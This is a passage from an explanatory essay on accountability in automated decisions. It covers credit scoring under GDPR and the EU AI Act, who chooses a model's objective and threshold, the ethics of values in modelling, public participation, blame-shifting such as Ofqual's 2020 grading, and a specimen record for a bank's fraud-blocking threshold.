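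SCHUFA has meanwhile simplified its main score. The version it announced in March 2026 uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, and consumers are supposed to be able to calculate it themselves. But *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) describes an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, published that September, which found that SCHUFA also runs other models, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism. Companies can also get additional credit data on request. Using different models makes sense, since people who pay their phone bills may still struggle with a mortgage. But if the bank used another score, an applicant who can recalculate the 12-criteria one learns little about why she was refused. CK was in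 a similar position when she received a favourable profile that the phone company never saw.

Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from the same day. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the directive entitles the consumer to an explanation from the lender, a chance to give her view and a review of the decision. The lender knows the threshold, so these rights cover what a credit bureau can't explain.

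### Proposed changes in Brussels

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list when companies may take solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. Banks would find it easier to justify automatic refusals. The change would not by itself reverse the ruling that a score can be a decision, and an applicant could still ask for a person to intervene.

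The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, more closely matches how a bureau and a bank divide the work. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and distinguishes the *provider*, who develops the system, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

| Provider, such as a bureau that builds a scoring system | Deployer, such as a bank that uses it |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and check the quality of the training data | Follow the instructions for use and monitor the system |
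| Document the system and state how accurate it is | Assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it |
| Design it so that people can oversee and override it | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| Have the system assessed for conformity with the Act | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected |

The last duty in the right-hand column is the most relevant to a refused applicant. A bank probably could not explain the main elements of a refusal without saying that the score fell below its threshold, though it might still withhold the exact figure. A bureau that sells only scores may count as both provider and deployer, and the bank might then say that it used only a number from the system, not the system itself. In SCHUFA, the court rejected a similar division of labour under the GDPR, but courts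 may not read the AI Act in the same way.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### When a reviewer counts as the decision-maker

After the SCHUFA ruling, a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every refusal. The court asked whether the bureau had produced the score automatically, and the employee's approval doesn't change that. The approval matters only if it leads the bank to rely less on the score.

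Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which the CJEU cites on other points in the Dun & Bradstreet case, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. At Bank A, an employee who sees only "88 percent" and knows that the threshold is 90 has no good reason to approve the loan, since the bank loses money on average by lending to people with that score. If she also sees that the applicant has a new permanent job, or that the unpaid bill belonged to a former flatmate, she may reasonably put the chance of repayment above 90 percent.

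The reviewer also needs to know what the threshold is for. If it is based on an assumed loss of €5,400 and this applicant has offered security, she can approve the loan without disputing the score. She must be able to do so without being punished, unlike the care coordinators at naviHealth who reportedly risked discipline for departing from a patient's predicted length of stay.

Employees may be reviewing applications properly even if they rarely reverse a rejection. Suppose they look at 1,000 applications below the threshold and approve 20. They may have rejected the other 980 without considering them, or those applicants may have had nothing to add. An inspector could learn more by checking how often the result changed for applicants who supplied new evidence, such as proof that a debt was not theirs. If 100 applicants did so and all 20 approvals were among them, the employees were probably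 reading the files. If approvals were no more common in that group than among the other applicants, the employees were probably not reading them.

Financial regulators became more sceptical in 2026 of relying on a person to check each output, though mainly because of generative AI and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that involving a person in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Firms had raised similar doubts with the Bank, whose *Summary of AI roundtables*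 (2026) also reports that several participants no longer thought it workable to validate complex models mainly by understanding how inputs lead to outputs.

The alternative is to put people in charge of the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review that predicts staff will move in stages from doing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. In June the Financial Stability Board asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

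For a lender, this would mean naming the manager who sets the 90 percent threshold and holding that person responsible for the resulting refusals. The manager could compare the threshold with actual defaults and recoveries and notice that the bank had overestimated its losses, which few employees reviewing single applications could do. But the manager would never see the individual applicant, and so could not find out that the unpaid bill was her flatmate's. A bank could therefore satisfy a financial supervisor that a named person controls its lending rule and still fail to give a refused applicant the human intervention required by Article 22.

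## Why the objective is set elsewhere, and who should set it

A bank can hold a manager responsible for its lending threshold only if a manager chose it. Researchers who have watched organisations build or buy predictive models have described several organisations where nobody clearly made such a choice. The modellers thought the client should set the objective, and the clients relied on the modellers or accepted whatever objective came with the software.

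### From a business goal to a cut-off

Passi and Barocas (2019) studied one such choice in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

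The two sides first agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. The data scientists couldn't predict that, because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. Credit scores seemed the best substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Then the business analysts mentioned that, according to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, and from then on a good lead meant anyone with a score above 500.

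That definition could have hidden everyone below 500 from dealers, including dealers willing to lend to them. The original plan would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to say yes, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. People could reasonably disagree about which approach was fairer. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics, and that missing data and the price of buying more shaped the definition far more. The company dropped the project when the model could barely separate people near the cut-off, so the rule never affected a borrower. Passi and Barocas chose this project because the work of defining the problem was unusually visible, though they saw similar patterns in other projects at the company.

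Default methods can set an objective with even less discussion. Chan and colleagues list several ways to pick a threshold from predictive performance alone, such as requiring the model to catch a minimum share of cases. Suppose the bank that screens 1,000 payments tells its supplier to catch at least half of all fraud. The riskiest 100 payments contain only 48 percent of the fraud, so the supplier has to block the next 200 as well. The bank is now acting on a cost ratio of at least 4:1, although it specified only the share of fraud to catch.

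### Buying the objective with the software

Public agencies often get their objective from a supplier. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies that buy machine-learning systems usually have no say in how the system trades false positives against false negatives, or in the confidence level required to flag someone. An agency making the same choices by regulation would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments. Federal law exempts contracts from that procedure, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase.

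In one of their examples, from 2002, the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops serving East African Muslims from accepting food stamps. Its software had treated large purchases a few minutes apart, and totals in whole dollars, as signs of fraud. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in groups, families without cars bought weeks of meat at once, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Using one model for every shop, instead of allowing for differences between communities, was a policy choice that looked like a detail of the software.

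City governments face similar difficulties. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not build AI systems themselves. Under purchasing rules, expensive contracts get the closest scrutiny, so in some cities a department could adopt a free or cheap tool without telling anyone. Cities had to sign contracts for paid systems before using them, and three interviewees regretted the terms once harms appeared. Some vendors did not volunteer even basic information. One procurement specialist said she didn't really know what the risks of AI were, and a buyer who doesn't know the risks is unlikely to ask who chose the threshold.

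Even a well-informed buyer may be able to adjust only a system's outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines software that predicts which students at a public college in Ontario will fail to finish. Under a typical contract, the vendor decides what to predict, which data to use and what to optimise. The college can move the threshold or adjust the scores, and it has to answer for the results. Working within the college's limits, the researchers used 168,550 student records and their own model to test six methods of making the outputs fairer. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

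The model gave international students high chances of success because most in the past had finished. A struggling international student might therefore never appear on an adviser's list. The college could flag more students until the list included him, but it would then also include many who were doing fine. A model that predicted who needs help, rather than who will finish a course, might identify him sooner, but only the vendor can make that change.

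### Two sides that each expect the other to decide

In-house teams and hired developers can also lose track of the objective. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for Dutch public bodies, nearly all in social security, for *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024). One developer said the municipality had helped define the performance measures, but two members of the development team made the final selection. A manager said managers relied on the technical team to say when a model was good enough on error rates and bias, and called this "a bit of a grey area".

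The developer who described choosing the measures also found it hard to get a clear answer about how the municipality would use the model, and said the team did not monitor what the municipality did with the results. The developers were not trying to take control. When a municipality asks whether a model is "good enough", it is asking how many wrongly suspected claimants are acceptable for each fraud found, but the wording makes this sound like a question for a statistician.

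### How often does this happen?

The evidence covers few organisations, and none of these studies used a random sample. Johnson and colleagues found their cities through personal contacts and acknowledge that large cities are over-represented. Dankloff and colleagues spoke to three developers, five managers and three advisers, but to no citizens affected by the systems. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz write in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that different people, departments or companies "often" do the modelling and the deciding, but they give no figures.

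In the widest survey, which Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. But some public bodies withheld material as trade secrets, so a missing document does not prove that nobody made a decision.

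It's fair to call this a common problem when US public bodies buy models, and the Dutch interviews suggest that it occurs outside the US too. Nobody has measured what share of decision layers it affects. We don't know whether private companies do better or worse, because few let researchers observe them for as long as six months.

### Can modellers avoid value judgements?

The case for letting modellers choose the objective begins with the argument that they can't avoid choosing. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt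 buckles isn't defective. A modeller who labels a payment "fraud" makes the same kind of judgement, and probably understands the trade-off between errors better than anyone else at the bank.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people act on those probabilities. Evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for treating animals but not for treating children, so no single verdict could suit every user. Similarly, a supplier whose fraud model serves two banks with different cost ratios may mislead one of them if it sends both the word "fraud" instead of a probability.

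Scantamburlo and colleagues turn Jeffrey's position into duties for the decision-maker and the modeller. The decision-maker tells the modeller what outcome to predict and which groups matter for fairness. The modeller returns calibrated probabilities, along with the model's performance, how its scores correspond to observed frequencies, and how the outcome varies between groups. The decision-maker combines these with a goal and is responsible for the result. Scantamburlo and colleagues also show that if a bank adds a requirement to treat groups equally, a calibrated probability is still the best thing the modeller can supply, and only the bank's rule has to change. On this view, a modeller who adjusts the predictions to make them "fair" takes a choice away from the bank and gives it worse information.

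The main objection to this division, made by the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that values enter long before anyone states a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in liver tissue counted as tumours. The more they counted, the more dangerous dioxin looked. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand but must not replace evidence. Modellers make similar choices when they use arrests as a proxy for crime, as Durham's police did, or decide which complaints count as confirmed fraud, and the probabilities they produce depend on those choices.

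Douglas's point shows that a modeller who reports probabilities hasn't stayed neutral, but it doesn't follow that the modeller should also choose the cost ratio. A bank that knows how its supplier defined fraud can allow for the definition or ask for another. It can do much less if it receives only a list of payments to block. Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are sometimes hard to separate, for instance when a credit agency builds banks' preferences into its model.

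In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) set out thirteen theses on using machine learning in institutions. The twelfth also leaves the choice of objective to others. The data scientist should present the possibilities and their consequences, and the "stakeholder" should choose. They add that the choice cannot be permanent. A prosecutor's office that uses scores to pick cases changes which witnesses its staff interview, and therefore which cases look strong the following year. But the theses don't cover whose view should prevail when stakeholders disagree, as the prosecutor, the victims and the accused might.

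### Making the rule in public

For public bodies, one answer is to treat the objective as a regulation. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automation blurs the distinction between making general rules and deciding individual cases, on which American administrative law depends. The public can usually comment before an agency makes a general rule, and a person can usually get a hearing when an agency decides their case. Software that applies a threshold to thousands of people makes a rule and decides cases at once, and can bypass both safeguards. In Citron's best-known example, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, changing who received help without a vote by any legislator or official. Citron wanted agencies to open such rules, and the code containing them, to public scrutiny.

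A learned model is harder to publish in a useful form than a programmer's rule, because nobody wrote down the pattern it follows. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to give public reasons for the choices people did make, such as which outcome to predict and which errors to tolerate. They also favour "contestable design", which lets the people who use a system see, question and revise these choices.

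Public rule-making has democratic authority that a supplier or a team of analysts lacks. It is also slow, and organised groups tend to dominate it. Some cities have resisted releasing their algorithms because people might game them. That worry is reasonable for a fraud threshold but weaker for a model that predicts house fires. An agency could avoid much of the delay by consulting on the objective and the cost ratio but not on every retraining. It would still need a procedure for emergencies, when consultation can easily end up coming after the decision, as it did with the lung allocation vote.

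### Giving decision subjects a vote

People who live with a decision know things about its drawbacks that officials don't, and they have a moral claim to be heard. In WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried to give such people direct influence over an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to community organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible deliveries that differed in, for example, distance, local poverty and how recently the recipient had received food. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the software adds up the rankings as votes.

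It uses the Borda count. Suppose five models rank three recipients, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three models put a nearby pantry first, a shelter in a poor district second and a large church third. The other two put the shelter first, the church second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 6 points, the shelter 7 and the church 2. The food goes to the shelter, even though the pantry had more first places, and no model ranked the shelter last.

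In this design a participant's opinion affects every delivery, whereas comments at a public meeting may have no effect. Somebody must still decide who votes, how much each group's votes count and which facts the models may consider. The method suits a charity whose participants all want the food to reach someone, but it would be harder to use for pretrial release, where a defendant and a previous victim may disagree about whether the system should exist.

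In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) doubt that most consultation gives people any such power. They cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI, most of which described projects that asked people for information without giving them authority. They also analysed 22 documents from three American cases, including Allegheny's screening tool. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can file, such as attendance figures and coded feedback. A demand not to deploy the system fits none of these categories, so it goes unrecorded, and the agency can truthfully say it consulted the community.

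Consistent with this account, one participant in the Dutch interviews recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model, and described their answer as "more of a general no to technology" than a response to a targeted question. The citizens may have misunderstood the proposal, as the participant believed, or understood it and refused.

Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. Participation partly avoided the problem in one case, Oakland, where an ordinance gives residents a formal part in decisions to buy police surveillance technology. However, organisers immediately saw that the ordinance's exception for urgent circumstances could be used to evade it. One test for any consultation is to ask beforehand which answers would change the threshold and whether any would stop the project.

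### Letting owners choose

There is a good argument for letting a privately owned bank decide how much fraud to tolerate, within the limits of discrimination, consumer and other law. Its owners bear the losses from bad decisions, and they know the business. Customers who dislike its fraud threshold can move to a bank with a different one, and regulators learn from comparing the two.

The case for letting the decision-maker set the objective is weaker when much of the cost falls on someone else. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 9 units, all of which it refunds to the customer, and a wrongly blocked payment costs the bank 1 unit and the stranded cardholder 2. Blocking the riskiest 300 payments costs the bank 336 units and blocking the riskiest 100 costs it 536, so it blocks 300. When the cardholders' costs are included, blocking 300 costs 756 units and blocking 100 costs 636. The bank's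 choice is right for the bank, but blocking 100 would cost the bank and its cardholders less in total.

Competition can correct this only if customers know how often each bank blocks honest payments and can easily switch. A nursing-home patient whose insurer stops paying halfway through a stay can't switch insurers in time. The harder it is for people to see how a firm's decisions affect customers, or to leave the firm, the stronger the case for a regulator to set limits on the objective, or at least to make firms count the harm to customers.

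### How the blame moves

When nobody has openly chosen the objective, people tend to blame a failure on whoever handled the decision last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot switched itself off after the speed sensors iced up, and pilots used to automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

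A fraud analyst could end up in the same position. If she releases a payment that proves fraudulent, her name is on the file, but nobody's name is recorded when the bank fails to flag a fraudulent payment because the threshold was too high. Elish's idea does not excuse an analyst who ignored a clear warning. An employer can fairly blame her if she had the information, time and authority to decide differently.

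Blame can also shift the other way, from officials to the software. In March 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools, England's education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange for grades without exams and to keep their spread similar to that of previous years as far as possible. Ofqual's model started from each school's past results in a subject, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the resulting grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were unreliable for them.

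The model achieved its objective fairly well. National A-level results were slightly higher than in 2019. But about 39 percent of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and a brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record could get a lower grade because of earlier pupils' results. Private schools benefited from the exception because they had more small classes. After days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August, except where they were higher than the teachers'. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

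The algorithm did what it was designed to do. Williamson, as minister, had asked for a stable national distribution of grades, and the easiest way to deliver one was to limit the grades each school could get. Ofqual shares the responsibility, since it designed the method, tested alternatives and knew that individual grades would often be wrong. It had also consulted the public in April, but people who accept stable standards in principle may feel differently when they see the effect on a particular child. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. Because his direction was public, anyone could at least trace the objective back to him.

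### A workable division of duties

None of the candidates can set the objective alone. Modellers understand the errors but have no authority to decide how much each should count. The public or a board can decide that only if someone explains what each choice would do. A workable arrangement therefore gives each a separate task.

The modeller should present several operating points alongside the organisation's current practice, state how many people each would help and harm, and disclose how the training data define the outcome. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a model has to be better than current practice, not perfect, and remark that organisations often resist describing what they do now because it is embarrassing. The consequences should be in units people can picture, such as miles, which OPTN's questions about lung patients left out.

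A named person or body then chooses an operating point and signs for it. In a public agency, this should be someone whom elected representatives can question, and who hears from the people affected before choosing. In a company, it should be a manager or committee with authority over the losses from both kinds of error. The supplier should not sign, even if its default is sensible. Staffing limits should be recorded separately from the cost ratio; Philadelphia's probation forecasts combined the two.

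Front-line staff need to know the objective as well as the recommendation. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who set a system's goals from those who make the final decision in each case, such as advisers in an employment office. An adviser who thinks the only goal is to get people into work quickly might offer training to whoever is most likely to find a job afterwards. If the agency also wants to encourage a particular group to gain qualifications, the adviser will unintentionally undermine that aim. The paper also proves that even if staff are allowed to change only a small share of the recommendations, an agency that ignores those changes can choose the wrong algorithm.

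For example, suppose the fraud analysts release 30 of the 300 blocked payments, and 25 turn out to be honest. At 9:1, the 25 correct releases save 25 units and the 5 frauds cost 45, so the overrides raise the total cost from 336 to 356, though the analysts may be pleased with their record. To lower the cost, they must be right more than nine times in ten. If the bank tells them this, they can be more careful or object that 9:1 undervalues the customers they speak to every day. They need a way to send that objection to the person who signed, because overriding one payment at a time won't change the ratio.

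Finally, someone has to record every change to the threshold, the objective or the definition of fraud, with a date and a reason, and review the results on a fixed schedule. Otherwise a temporary adjustment during a busy month can become permanent policy.

### A specimen record

The record for the bank's payments could fit on one page. Its figures come from the invented example, and its job titles, dates and past events are also invented.

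| Entry | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Action | Block a card payment until the customer confirms it |
| Objective | Lowest combined cost of missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments |
| Cost ratio | 9:1. A wrong block counts as 1 unit, including the customer's trouble |
| Threshold | Block at a fraud probability of 10 percent or more |
| Expected results per 1,000 payments | 300 blocked, of which 90 fraudulent and 210 honest; 14 frauds missed |
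| Main alternative | Block only the riskiest 100: 160 fewer wrong blocks, 40 more missed frauds |
| Sensitivity | The same payments are blocked at any ratio from 4:1 to 49:1 |
| Staff limit | Enough analysts to call 300 customers per 1,000 payments; the limit does not affect the threshold |
| Known weakness | "Fraud" means fraud that a customer reported or confirmed, so the model learns nothing from fraud nobody noticed |
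| Signed by | Head of payments, for the board's risk committee, 1 September 2026 |
| Challenges | Customers can ask an analyst to release a payment. Analysts can ask the head of payments to reconsider the ratio, and get a written answer within 30 days |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or at once if less than 10 percent of the payments rated at 20 percent prove fraudulent |
| Last change | Threshold lowered from one third (a ratio of 2:1) after the bank added the cost of investigations to each missed fraud |

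The bank would not want to publish all of this, since fraudsters could then keep their payments just below the threshold. It could give the full record to its regulator and auditors, and publish only the objective, the two error rates and the job title of the person who signed.

A member of the risk committee could use the record to question the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues suggest considering the default decision, meaning what someone would do without a prediction. Without the model, the bank could only block every payment, causing 896 units of harm, or block none, causing 936. At 9:1 it ought to block them all. If the head of payments finds that absurd, then either the true ratio is below about 8.6:1, or wrong blocks become more harmful as they multiply and customers start to leave. Correcting the ratio to 8:1 would not change which of today's payments the bank blocks. It could matter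 after the next model update if some payments then had a fraud probability between 10 and 11 percent.
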